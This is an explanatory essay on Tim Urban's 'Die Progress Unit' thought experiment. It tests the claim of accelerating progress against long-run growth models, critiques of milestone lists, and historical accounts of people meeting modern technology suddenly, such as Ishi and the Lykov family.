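# Tim Urban's Die Progress Unit: how much change would shock a time traveller to death

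## The time traveller from 1750 and the argument built on him

A Die Progress Unit, or DPU, is the amount of human progress that would make a time traveller from the past die of shock. The blogger Tim Urban coined the term in *The AI Revolution* (2015), a two-part post on artificial intelligence for Wait But Why, his site of long explanatory essays illustrated with stick figures. The first part, "The Road to Superintelligence", appeared on 22 January 2015, and the second, "Our Immortality or Extinction", five days later. Urban was an outsider to the subject, and told his readers that he had spent three weeks researching it, could hardly believe what he was reading, and had decided that AI was by far the most important topic for the future. He introduces the DPU near the start, before explaining anything about AI, to persuade readers that history has been speeding up and that they should expect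 far more change in their own lifetimes than feels natural.

### Five trips in a time machine

Urban begins by imagining a man brought from 1750 to 2015. Urban describes 1750 as a time when long-distance communication meant shouting or firing a cannon and all transport ran on hay. In 2015 the man sees cars racing along a highway, meets people who were across the ocean that morning, watches a match being played 1,000 miles away and hears a musical performance from fifty years earlier. Urban shows him a phone that can take pictures, show where they are on a map and let them talk face to face with someone on the other side of the country. All this happens before anyone mentions the internet, nuclear weapons or general relativity. Urban thinks surprise is too weak a word for the man's reaction and that the shock might actually kill him.

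The man from 1750 then wants to shock someone the same way. He goes back a similar number of years and brings someone from around 1500 to 1750. This visitor learns startling things about space and physics, is impressed by European imperialism and has to revise his map of the world, but everyday life in 1750 does not shock him to death. To find someone it would kill, the man from 1750 has to go back much further, perhaps to about 12,000 BC, before farming gave rise to cities. Urban thinks a hunter-gatherer who saw the towering churches, ocean-crossing ships and vast empires of 1750 would probably die.

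The hunter-gatherer then brings someone from 24,000 BC to 12,000 BC, but the visitor doesn't see the point. To shock someone to death, the hunter-gatherer must go back more than 100,000 years and fetch a person who has never encountered fire or language. Three of the five trips end in a death, and each of those three spans one DPU.

| Traveller's own time | Destination | Years for one DPU |
|---|---|---|
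| More than 100,000 years before 12,000 BC | 12,000 BC | Over 100,000 |
| About 12,000 BC | 1750 | About 12,000 in Urban's rounding; 13,750 by the calendar |
| 1750 | 2015 | 265 |

By Urban's dates, the interval shrinks at least sevenfold and then about fiftyfold. He offers no evidence for any of the five verdicts, and whether anyone would really die is a separate question. The intervals are also upper limits, because he tries so few starting points. He does not consider, for example, bringing an Egyptian from 2500 BC to 1750. If the Egyptian would have died too, the middle interval drops to about 4,000 years. The trip from 1500 rules out only an interval of 250 years or less, so the five verdicts, read strictly, would allow a DPU of 260 years before 1750 and another of 260 years before 2015. Urban excludes that reading with a further judgement that 1500 and 1750 were much more alike than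 1750 and 2015.

Urban also does not specify whether shock depends on the quantity of new things or on the factor by which the world's powers have grown. If it depends on quantity, ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time, is enough to make the intervals shrink. If it depends on the growth factor, exponential growth gives intervals of equal length, and they shrink only if the doubling time itself gets shorter.

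### Kurzweil's law and its arithmetic

Urban explains the speed-up with the law of accelerating returns, an idea he takes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In Urban's version, more advanced societies progress faster because they are more advanced. People in the nineteenth century knew more and had better technology than people in the fifteenth, so they made more advances.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, makes a much larger claim, covering biological evolution as well as technology. He argues that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the methods for building the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which increases the rate of exponential growth. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, and a new method replaces it.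 His best numbers come from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His claims about technology as a whole are looser, for instance that the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it.

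Kurzweil nevertheless estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years. At that rate, it would double ten times in a century, so each century would bring 1,024 (2^10) times the progress of the one before. Kurzweil himself gives a slightly lower figure, expecting the twenty-first century to see "almost a thousand times" the technological change of the twentieth.

Kurzweil measures progress in years at the pace of 2000. His figures fit a count in which the first decade of the twenty-first century runs at twice that pace, yielding 20 years' worth of progress, and each later decade yields double the one before. The ten decades add up to 20,460, which he rounds to 20,000. He estimates that the twentieth century, which was slower for most of its length, produced only about 25 years' worth, and 20,000 is 800 times that. *The Singularity*, his talk for the website Edge, gave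 the same totals for the two centuries and added that the next 25 years would bring four times the progress of the whole twentieth century. The count gives the same result, since 20, 40 and half of 80 add up to 100, which is four times 25.

Urban also credits Kurzweil with a slightly different set of numbers. At the rate of progress in 2000, the twentieth century's progress would have taken 20 years. By these numbers, the same amount of progress occurred between 2000 and 2014, and would occur again in the seven years to 2021. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, those two periods do bring almost exactly equal progress. A couple of decades later, according to the forecast, that much progress would occur several times in one year. Ten-year doubling alone reaches that rate only in the mid-2050s, so here the forecast relies on the second layer of growth too.

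The whole argument treats progress as a single quantity with a measurable rate. In *Anxious Avenue vs. Confident Corner* (2015), a MetaFilter discussion of Urban's post, one reader objected that believers in runaway technology reduce both intelligence and technological progress to single numbers on a graph. The objection is fair. Kurzweil measured the price of computation, which is a poor guide to what would astonish a man from 1750. An aeroplane would probably astonish him more than cheap computing would.

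### Back to the Future

Urban thinks the same law applies over thirty years. In the 1985 film *Back to the Future*, the teenager Marty McFly travels to 1955 and is surprised by the newness of television, the price of soda, the slang, and an audience that dislikes shrill electric guitar. Urban imagines a 2015 remake that sends its hero to 1985. He says a teenager born in the late 1990s would find a world without the internet, mobile phones or personal computers, and would be far more out of place than Marty was in 1955. Personal computers were on sale in 1985, though few homes had one. Urban concludes that progress was faster on average between 1985 and 2015 than between 1955 and 1985.

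Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on AI safety, singled out this sentence in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015). He warned that the claim is "heavily debated" and may be true of information technology but false of energy or transport. A MetaFilter reader called mhum recalled hearing the thought experiment with the opposite moral, in which a person from 1950 copes with 2000 but is lost in 1900 without the electric grid, indoor plumbing, antibiotics, cars or planes. Both versions send people backwards, so they fit poorly with the DPU, because missing things one relies on is a different experience from meeting things one cannot explain.

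### The forecast for 2030, and why readers would doubt it

In the full text that Gizmodo republished, Urban then writes that if Kurzweil and those who agree with him are right, people may be "as blown away by 2030 as our 1750 guy was by 2015". The next DPU might take only a couple of decades, and the world of 2050 might be so different that people of 2015 would barely recognise it. These claims are conditional, and "a couple of decades" allows for a date after 2030. A few lines later he is bolder, saying that anyone looking at history should logically predict this kind of change.

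The next DPU would have come even earlier under Kurzweil's arithmetic. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, each decade brings as much progress as all earlier time combined. Had that pace held since 1750, the decade after 2015 would have matched all the change that overwhelmed the first traveller, completing the next DPU in 2025.

Urban expects readers to dismiss his argument and gives three reasons why that would be a mistake. One is that people extend the past in a straight line, assuming the next thirty years will bring roughly as much change as the last thirty. More careful forecasters use the current pace, but Urban thinks they also predict far too little change, because the pace will rise. For example, if the pace has been doubling every ten years, the last three decades brought roughly 13 years of progress at today's rate. The next three would bring 30 if the pace held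 steady and roughly 100 if it kept doubling. The man from 1750 made the straight-line mistake when he assumed that a guest from 1500 would be as stunned as he had been.

Recent history can also mislead, because any short piece of an exponential curve looks straight and progress is uneven. Urban takes from Kurzweil the idea that each new technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then a rapid rise, then a levelling off. He places the steep part of the latest curve between 1995 and 2007, when internet use grew rapidly and Google, Facebook and the smartphone appeared, and concedes that 2008 to 2015 had been less groundbreaking. He argues that someone judging from those quieter years would underestimate future progress, because another period of rapid growth might be about to start. This may well be right, but it makes the larger claim hard to test over short periods, since fast years count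 as evidence of acceleration while slow years can be explained as the flat part of an S-curve.

Finally, people judge how fast things change from their own experience, which also limits what they can imagine. Urban cites Kurzweil's remark that his phone is a millionth the size and a millionth the price of the computer he used at MIT forty years earlier, and a thousand times more powerful. Few people could have pictured that in advance, and the next such step is just as hard to picture. Urban adds that readers told they might live to 150, or never die, will dismiss the idea because everyone so far has died. He replies that nobody flew in aeroplanes before aeroplanes existed. These are reasons to distrust a feeling of disbelief, but they don't support the forecast itself or rebut doubts based on the figures.

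### The step to superintelligence

The passage ends by comparing human progress to evolution, which made larger and larger leaps until one of them, the human being, changed what it meant for any creature to live on Earth. Urban argues that a species that makes ever bigger and faster leaps will eventually make one that transforms its own life just as completely. His next heading is "The Road to Superintelligence", where superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

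Urban goes on to apply the curve to artificial intelligence. He notes that $1,000 could buy about a trillionth of the human brain's computing power in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015, a pace that would match the brain by 2025. He then describes an AI system that improves its own intelligence, which makes it better at improving itself, so its intelligence grows ever faster. He calls this intelligence explosion "the ultimate example of The Law of Accelerating Returns". He opens the second part of *The AI Revolution* by reminding readers that past exponential progress suggests human-level AI may be closer than it seems.

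Urban's case for superintelligence depends little on the time traveller, according to Muehlhauser, who thought that most of what Urban wrote would hold whichever way the debate about the pace of technology came out. That seems correct, because Urban also appeals to surveys of experts, whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, and to the speed of computer hardware compared with neurons. The DPU makes readers less inclined to assume that such drastic change does not happen.

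### How the device travelled

The first part of Urban's series had 22,000 shares on social media by the day the second part came out, according to *The AI Revolution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That post recommended the series and predicted it would be the standard popular introduction to AI risk for the next few years. By May, Muehlhauser counted the two parts among the most-read introductions to machine superintelligence since Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, first published in 2005. Guan (2015), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, called the series a "perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*.

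Urban later told the time traveller story on stage at the Wharton business school. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, reported that he made the man from 1750 George Washington, who turned eighteen that year, and the visitor from 1500 Leonardo da Vinci. Urban thought Washington would die and had "a hard time thinking da Vinci would". The magazine described the Die Progress Unit (DPU) as tongue-in-cheek, though not entirely. Urban argued that DPUs were getting dramatically shorter, which suggested that "we're living in a not-very-normal time".

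BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, still assigns the post as one of three main readings on the intelligence explosion in *Unit 2* of a course. It has also made an audio version of Urban's *The AI Revolution*, and describes him as using historical analogies to show why AI progress might accelerate much faster than people expect. The analogies have lasted better than the technical material around them, such as Urban's statement in 2015 that telling a dog from a cat was spectacularly difficult for a computer.

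### The argument as premises

The numbered premises below restate Urban's argument, which he never sets out in steps himself. The forecast in step 5 depends on the first four.

1. At any point in history, some amount of progress would be enough to kill a traveller by shock, and that amount can serve as one unit for a hunter-gatherer and a man of 1750 alike.
2. The time humanity needs to make one unit of progress has shrunk, from over 100,000 years to about 12,000 and then to 265.
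3. It shrank because progress feeds on itself: advanced societies advance faster because they are advanced.
4. This feedback was still working in recent decades. The years from 1985 to 2015 brought more change than the years from 1955 to 1985, and the quiet stretch after 2008 was a pause between S-curves.
5. The feedback will continue, so the next unit might take only a couple of decades, and 2030 could shock people of 2015 as 2015 would have shocked the man from 1750.
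6. The feeling that this is absurd counts for little, because people extrapolate in straight lines, misread recent history and trust their own experience too much.
7. Artificial intelligence could bring the greatest leap of all, since a machine that improves itself would be the extreme case of the feedback in step 3.

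## What records of growth and invention say about the shrinking interval

Urban's three intervals are not enough to date the next DPU. The interval shrinks at least sevenfold, to about 13,750 years, and then about 52-fold, to 265. The next DPU would take about 36 years and end in 2051 if the interval shrinks sevenfold again, but would have taken five years and ended in 2020 if it shrinks 52-fold. Extending either series gives absurd results, because intervals that keep shrinking by a constant factor add up to a finite total. At the sevenfold rate, infinitely many DPUs would pass by about 2057.

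Urban is also imprecise about the dates. In his summary he shortens the last interval from 265 years to "a couple hundred", and using 200 years raises the second drop from 52-fold to 69-fold.

### The kind of growth the intervals require

If the DPU has a precise definition, the lengths of the intervals limit what shape growth can take. The following derivation is not Urban's. If a DPU is a fixed proportional gain, exponential growth makes every interval the same length, so any shrinking rules out exponential growth.

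If a DPU is a fixed absolute gain, D, in some measure of human capability, three DPUs raise capability from its starting level, L, to L + D, then L + 2D, then L + 3D. If capability grows exponentially at rate g, the second DPU takes ln[(L + 2D)/(L + D)]/g years and the third takes ln[(L + 3D)/(L + 2D)]/g. The ratio of the second interval to the third is largest when L is zero, where it is ln 2 / ln 1.5, or about 1.71, so a single exponential cannot produce a 52-fold drop. A drop that large requires either faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter, or a jump from one growth mode (a long period with a roughly steady doubling time) to another.

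Changing the dates does not easily make the intervals fit a single exponential. If the last interval is 265 years, a single exponential limits the middle one to 453 years, so someone from about 1300 would have to die of shock in 1750. That is hard to believe, because people in both years relied on horses, sails and firewood. The earlier, sevenfold drop is weaker evidence, because a single exponential can produce it if humanity started with less than one per cent of a DPU. If a DPU is an absolute gain, only the interval containing the industrial revolution requires a change in the pattern of growth.

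### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson explains the change as a jump. He modelled world product, the market value of everything the world produces, over two million years. Nobody recorded it for most of that time, so Hanson used a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had estimated it from population by assuming that consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced DeLong's figures with newer population estimates, based partly on genetics. This gave him 54 data points.

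A sum of four exponentials fitted these points with an average error of 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date (here 2004), had an average error of 10%. Hanson preferred a third model, which uses only three exponentials. It combines an old growth mode x and a new one y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), and the larger a is, the more sudden the switch. Farming replaced hunting fairly sharply (a = 2.4), probably because the two competed for land and labour. Industry replaced farming much more gradually (a = 0.094).

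| Growth mode | Doubling time of world product | Year it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The odd-looking date for industry follows from the slow transition. World product was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and in his model that rate is a halfway stage.

Urban's three fatal trips roughly match these modes, ending near the start of farming, near the start of industry and in the industrial present, so the growth in world output between those points can be used to size a DPU. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman's study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. Output therefore grew about 460-fold in the first period and 100-fold in the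 second. It last doubled between 2000 and 2019, and at that pace another hundredfold increase would take about 125 years. If growth comes in modes, the interval stops shrinking once growth within a mode becomes steady, and the next DPU would arrive in the 2140s unless a faster mode began first.

Hanson thought the world economy might enter a faster growth mode. If the next jump in growth rates resembled the earlier ones, world product would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century, with a doubling time of "days, not years". His estimates of when it would start varied much more. His preferred model gave 1976 or 1996, both already past, and the sum of four exponentials gave dates from 1963 to 2162. Hanson has little more basis for a date than Urban has with two ratios, because there are so few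 past transitions to work from.

### Kremer's smooth acceleration

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, describes how progress could speed up without jumps. Inventing something takes the same work however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and technology improves at twice the rate. Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows to the largest size existing technology can feed. Better technology then means more people, who improve technology faster still. In Kremer's equation, population grows at a yearly rate of gp/(1 − α), where p is population, g is each person's research productivity and 1 − α is the share of output due to land.

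His population table fits this well for most of history. Around 10,000 BC there were about 4 million people, growing by 0.0045% a year. By 1750 there were 720 million, growing by 0.45%, so population had risen 180-fold and its growth rate about 100-fold. Kremer also compared societies isolated from one another and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change.

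This model produces the pattern Urban describes. If a DPU multiplies population by some factor F, each DPU takes 1/F as long as the one before. The model also leads to the same impossible ending. Roodman recounts that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve in 1960 and projected, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half. Kremer explains the slowdown by supposing that once incomes are high enough, people have fewer children as they get richer.

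Even where the model fits, population is a poor measure of shock, because a time traveller might barely notice that there were more people. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, a page of notes for his economic history course, writes that between 5000 BC and 1500 better technology led to more people rather than better lives. A farmer carried forward a thousand years within that period would often have found more villages and much the same work. This supports Urban's judgement that centuries could pass without enough change to kill anyone.

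### How much the early figures can bear

Judging whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps requires population figures for periods when almost nobody counted people. In a 1998 paper reproduced on the page *20 Century*, DeLong noted that nearly all the long-run population estimates are close together, but warned that this agreement doesn't show they are correct. For 5000 BC, one estimate is about eight times the others.

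In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reported that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not used, and found that the best-grounded ones were weak evidence against smooth acceleration. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well.

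In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano conceded that the population of AD 1 is too uncertain to use. An error of a factor of 1.5 could erase the apparent speed-up between the 10,000 years before that date and the 1,500 years after it. He still favoured smooth acceleration because he thought a model with three separate exponentials fitted badly after 1500, where the data are best, even though its extra parameters should help it fit better.

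Roodman tested the smooth version with a model in which growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger but is also subject to random shocks. He fitted the model to the data up to a given date and compared the next figure with its predictions. World output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman took the three high figures in a row as strong evidence that the nineteenth century broke with the past. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, he accepted that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic", but pointed out that extrapolating Hanson's episodes also leads to explosive growth.

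This dispute doesn't undermine the 52-fold drop, because everyone in it agrees that growth was far faster after 1800 than before, but it does affect what to expect of the next interval. Roodman's smooth model reaches infinite output around 2047, give or take 16 years, though he does not take that literally. If growth instead sped up because of a one-off change, that change gives no reason to expect another.

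The oldest interval has the least evidence behind it, though the claim that it was longer than later ones is fairly safe. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, an economics paper, describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed, with very limited change over tens of millennia. This makes it plausible that Urban's visitor from 24,000 BC would be unimpressed by 12,000 BC.

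### The last 150 years

An interval of 265 years gives only the average pace of change, and the pace may have risen and then fallen during that time. The economist Robert Gordon argues that life in the United States changed more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. If he is right, the larger changes came earlier, contrary to the *Back to the Future* comparison. DeLong (2017), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, also divides modern history at 1870. In his account, the British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities before that date, and the long twentieth century that followed set the patterns of life the world is likely to grow into.

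Someone taken from 1870 to 1970 would encounter cars, aeroplanes, telephones, light bulbs, films and television for the first time, and would learn that people had walked on the Moon. Someone taken from 1915 to 2015 would already know about most of those machines. The internet and the smartphone would astonish them, but they would probably be less lost than the first traveller. On Gordon's view, the DPU may have been shortest for people born in the mid-nineteenth century, and may have been getting longer when Urban wrote.

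In his reply to Urban, Muehlhauser listed Gordon, the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Peter Thiel among those who think innovation has slowed, and named several critics of their arguments. His distinction between information technology and other technologies explains much of the dispute. Computing improved enormously between 1985 and 2015, while an airliner of 2015 flew no faster than one of 1970. Whether progress as a whole sped up depends on how much weight each technology gets, and there is no agreed set of weights.

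Muehlhauser thought most of Urban's case did not depend on whether overall progress was speeding up, but the claim that the next DPU might take only a couple of decades does. If overall progress was slowing in 2015, readers had no general historical reason to expect a DPU that soon, and the forecast had to rest on arguments about AI alone.

There is also reason to doubt that being advanced, by itself, makes a society advance faster, because easy discoveries come first. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, points out that doctors in the 1860s could reduce deaths from infection by washing their hands, whereas their successors have to sequence genomes and print mRNA. Kremer discusses a version of his model, proposed by Charles Jones, that allows for this. In it, a constant number of researchers produces a falling rate of growth, and steady growth requires ever more researchers.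 However, The Roots of Progress questions whether harder research explains the recent slowdown, because research productivity was already falling when growth was at its fastest.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that growth rates rose over the long run but have been roughly constant since 1900. It also explains how AI could change that. If machines can replace workers very effectively, more capital produces more output, which pays for still more capital, without the need for more people. Standard growth models with that assumption typically predict explosive growth. This argument is much better support for a short next interval than the shrinking of earlier intervals, but it depends on what AI turns out to be able to do.

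### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil also argues for acceleration with lists of major events, from the Big Bang to the internet, in which the gaps between events keep shrinking. The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled the data, objected to how Kurzweil used them. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that one of his fourteen lists had arrived without dates, which he filled in himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen others, and presented all fifteen as independent sources.

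Modis argued that the shrinking gaps between milestones belong to the early part of an S-curve. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) compares forecasts from an exponential and an S-curve. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022, while the S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone after the internet and expects another around 2050. The 28-year gap between the internet and AI is twice what the exponential predicted and ten years shorter than the S-curve predicted. The exponential forecast has clearly failed, but the comparison is a weak test of the S-curve because Modis himself decided that AI counted as a milestone.

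Both curves may reflect human memory, because people know recent events in more detail and forget most old ones. That alone could make milestones cluster near the present. In an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, Modis recalls being told that Facebook was as important as the internet, and wonders whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, finds that the gaps between notable events have shrunk exponentially over 40,000 years, then asks whether this is just a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past.

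The effect could make the gaps between listed events shrink even if progress were steady. Suppose important events have always happened at a constant rate, and that an event ten times older is ten times less likely to make the list. The period from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago is ten times as long as the period from 1,000 to 100 years ago, but it supplies the same number of entries. The gaps then shrink by a constant factor all the way to the present, although events have not become more frequent. A list made in any other century would show the same crowding towards its own date. *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on the website The Technium, similarly argues that a technological singularity will always appear to be about to happen.

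This objection partly applies to Urban's series, because he also judges remote periods from very little detail. His first traveller must come from before people used fire, and that date is unsettled. Modis put the domestication of fire about 325,000 years ago in 2012 and 700,000 years ago in 2025. Using the older date increases the first drop in Urban's series from about 23-fold to about 50-fold. The drop after 1750 is much more secure, because population and output grew far faster in the industrial era, and that difference is not an effect of how we remember the past.

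## How people have reacted to sudden contact with unfamiliar technology

Urban's unit depends on the claim that a large enough jump forward would overwhelm the person who makes it. Growth figures measure how fast output and population rose, but they don't show how anyone would feel on encountering the result. Urban was half joking about death, so it is fairer to ask first whether sudden contact with far more advanced technology causes extreme shock, and then whether it could kill. Nobody has skipped 265 years, but a few people encountered twentieth-century machines with little or no preparation, and witnesses recorded their reactions.

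### Ishi in San Francisco

Ishi belonged to the Yahi, a people of northern California whom settlers had almost wiped out by the early 1870s. He hid for about forty years, first with a handful of other survivors and then alone. In late August 1911, aged about fifty and half starved, he came to a slaughterhouse near Oroville. The anthropologists Alfred Kroeber and Thomas Waterman arranged for him to live at the University of California's museum in San Francisco, where he worked as an assistant janitor.

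Ishi was terrified at first, but of people rather than technology. The surgeon Saxton Pope, in *Hunting With Ishi* (1974, reprinting chapters from 1923), describes him as sick with fear when armed men handcuffed him. Settlers had killed most of his people, and he assumed they would kill him too.

The city's machines disturbed him much less. C. W. Ceram writes in *The Last Stone Age American* that cars and wagons did not startle Ishi on his first walks, although the Yahi had no wheels. Tall buildings did not impress him because the cliffs at home were higher. According to FoundSF's *Ishi*, when someone showed him an aeroplane, he asked whether there was a white man up there. Trains did impress him deeply. He had heard them in the distance for years and thought they were demons, but he was soon riding the trolley alone. In 1915 he still spent hours watching trolley cars and believed that a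 supernatural power drove them, according to the Berkeley Historical Plaque Project's *Ishi, Yahi Indian*. Pope, who became his doctor and close friend, says he marvelled at many inventions and appreciated matches.

The number of people overwhelmed Ishi. According to the Anderson Valley Advertiser's *When Native Met City Lights*, Kroeber drove him to the ocean, expecting the surf to interest him, but Ishi looked at the thousands of people on the beach and kept repeating "hansi saltu", or "many white people". At the theatre he watched the audience and ignored the acrobats. Jace Weaver, speaking on BackStory's *Ishi, The Survivor*, says that crowds could leave him rigid and unable to speak. Ceram mentions only one moment of sheer horror in the city, when Ishi wandered into a hospital morgue and saw the bodies.

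Ishi learned several hundred words of English and became expert with the file, saw and vise. When his friends proposed an expedition to his homeland, he objected, pointing to the museum's bath, heating and chairs. He went with them in 1914 but did not want to stay. He had little immunity to city diseases, caught one infection after another and died of tuberculosis in March 1916.

### The New Guinea highlanders

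In 1930 the Australian gold prospectors Michael Leahy and Michael Dwyer walked into the highlands of New Guinea, where about a million people lived. Outsiders had thought the area was uninhabited. Leahy returned with his brothers over the next few years and filmed some of their meetings with the highlanders. Half a century later Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed people from both sides for a documentary and then a book, both called *First Contact*. Australian Screen's notes on the documentary list aeroplanes, rifles, steel axes, tin cans and a gramophone among the brothers' equipment.

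The highlanders worked with stone axes. Seashells had reached them through trade, but they knew nothing of the white people who had been on the coast for fifty years, according to a reader's notes on the book *First Contact* (mindstalk, 2016). Many ran away when they first saw the strangers. The University of Hawaii catalogue entry for a film Leahy shot in 1933 lists "terrified spectators" at an airstrip.

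The highlanders quickly decided that the visitors were dead relatives who had come back. Connolly and Anderson thought this belief in spirits helped people come to terms with an event for which nothing had prepared them. In passages from their book reproduced in *Points Unknown*, witnesses recall mistaking the expedition's lanterns for the moon, or a piece of it. One crowd scattered when Dwyer took out his false teeth, a deliberate trick. Wealthy Europeans already wore false teeth in 1750.

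People also investigated the visitors. One man hid to see where they relieved themselves, and others then inspected the latrine and concluded from the smell that the strangers were much like them. Highlanders soon worked out how dangerous the newcomers were and what they could gain from them, and supplied food and labour in return for shells and axes. Leahy's party shot a pig to demonstrate its guns, and highlanders who stole from the prospectors or attacked them were sometimes shot dead, according to *First Contact*, from Australia's national film archive. These accounts mention no death from fright, and the witnesses remembered much of the episode with amusement.

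### The Lykovs in the taiga

Karp Lykov belonged to the Old Believers, a Russian Orthodox sect that worships as Russians did in the seventeenth century. In 1936, after a Communist patrol shot his brother beside him, he fled into the Siberian forest with his wife and two children. They had two more children there, and his wife starved to death in 1961. In 1978 a helicopter crew spotted the family's garden more than 150 miles from the nearest settlement, and four geologists went to investigate. The family had spent 42 years almost entirely alone, though the youngest daughter, Agafia, later said that local people had been in contact with them.

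The family's first meeting with the geologists caused a reaction close to the one Urban imagines. Smithsonian magazine's *This Russian Family Lived Alone in the Siberian Wilderness for 40 Years*, which draws on a book by the journalist Vasily Peskov, describes one daughter praying in hysterics that this was a punishment for sin while the other sank to the floor. The geologists had not yet shown them any new technology, so the arrival of strangers evidently caused the reaction. After about half an hour the family came outside, still frightened but curious.

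New inventions usually delighted Karp. He had noticed satellites crossing the sky in the 1950s and correctly guessed that people were sending up fires that looked like stars, but he refused to believe that anyone had walked on the Moon. A cellophane packet amazed him most, and he described it as glass that crumpled. His son Dmitry spent hours at the geologists' sawmill, watching it finish in moments a log that would have taken him a day or two to plane. The whole family found television irresistible and prayed for forgiveness after watching it. Agafia accepted a battery torch but regarded matches as sinful.

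Three of the four children died in the autumn of 1981, apparently from physical illness rather than the shock of contact. Two had kidney failure, most likely from decades of poor diet. Dmitry refused evacuation to a hospital and died of pneumonia, which might have begun with an infection from his new friends. Karp lived until 1988. Agafia toured the country for a month and went home. In 2013 she told an interviewer that cars and dirty air made the outside world frightening, but in old age she uses a satellite telephone every day.

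### How far these cases resemble time travel

These people lived at the same time as those they met and had histories of their own, which the label "Stone Age" obscures. Ishi had listened to trains for years and, as Ceram describes, the Yahi had fought settlers and attacked a ranch, though Pope believed that civilisation had left Ishi completely untouched. *Native History*, from the Native American news outlet ICT, adds that calling Ishi the last of the Yahi was an exaggeration, because descendants of his people are still alive.

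The evidence also comes mostly from outsiders. Few people could speak to Ishi in his own language, and Pope describes him as very reserved, so he may have been more shaken than he looked. Connolly and Anderson recorded highlanders' own memories, but most of the witnesses were children or teenagers at the time. *Watching first contact*, a scholarly review of the documentary, points out that the explorers were acting out their roles for their own cameras. The anthropologist Schieffelin (2009), in *Early Contact as Drama and Manipulation in the Southern Highlands*, says such stories interest people partly because of their drama and romance. A taste for drama would lead storytellers to exaggerate astonishment, so reports of calm deserve some extra weight.

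Ishi is the closest match to the man from 1750, because he moved into a modern city. The highlanders saw aeroplanes but no streets full of cars, and the Lykovs encountered modern objects a few at a time. But Urban's traveller would have a friendly guide and know he was in the future, whereas Ishi and the highlanders had to work out whether the strangers would kill them.

### Franklin's cask of Madeira

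Benjamin Franklin, who turned 44 in 1750, wanted to see the future. In April 1773 he wrote to the French physician Jacques Barbeu-Dubourg about three flies that had fallen out of a bottle of Madeira, having apparently drowned when the wine was bottled in Virginia. Franklin laid them in the sun in London, and two recovered within three hours and flew off. He wished someone could invent a way to preserve people similarly, because he had "a very ardent desire" to see America a hundred years later. In the same letter, reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Time Machine* (2013), he wrote that he would prefer immersion in a cask of Madeira "with a few friends" to an ordinary death.

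Franklin explained the attraction in a later letter to the president of the Royal Society, available through the online bookshop LitRes. He expected discoveries "of which we have at present no conception" and was "almost sorry" to have been born "so soon". He also mentioned an experiment in which a vast globe had risen into the air.

Franklin was joking about the wine, and he was exceptionally curious and knew more science than almost anyone. He also imagined a trip of only 100 years, which might fall short of one DPU. Still, his letters show that a person of that era could expect to be astonished and look forward to it. Urban's traveller doesn't seem to expect anything of the kind, which makes him easier to shock.

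### Can shock kill?

Sudden emotion can kill, though it rarely does. In stress cardiomyopathy, also called broken-heart syndrome, a surge of stress hormones temporarily weakens the heart's main pumping chamber. Most patients recover, but some die. Typical emotional triggers are bereavement, fear and violent quarrels. Doctors have also described cases after happy surprises, but far fewer.

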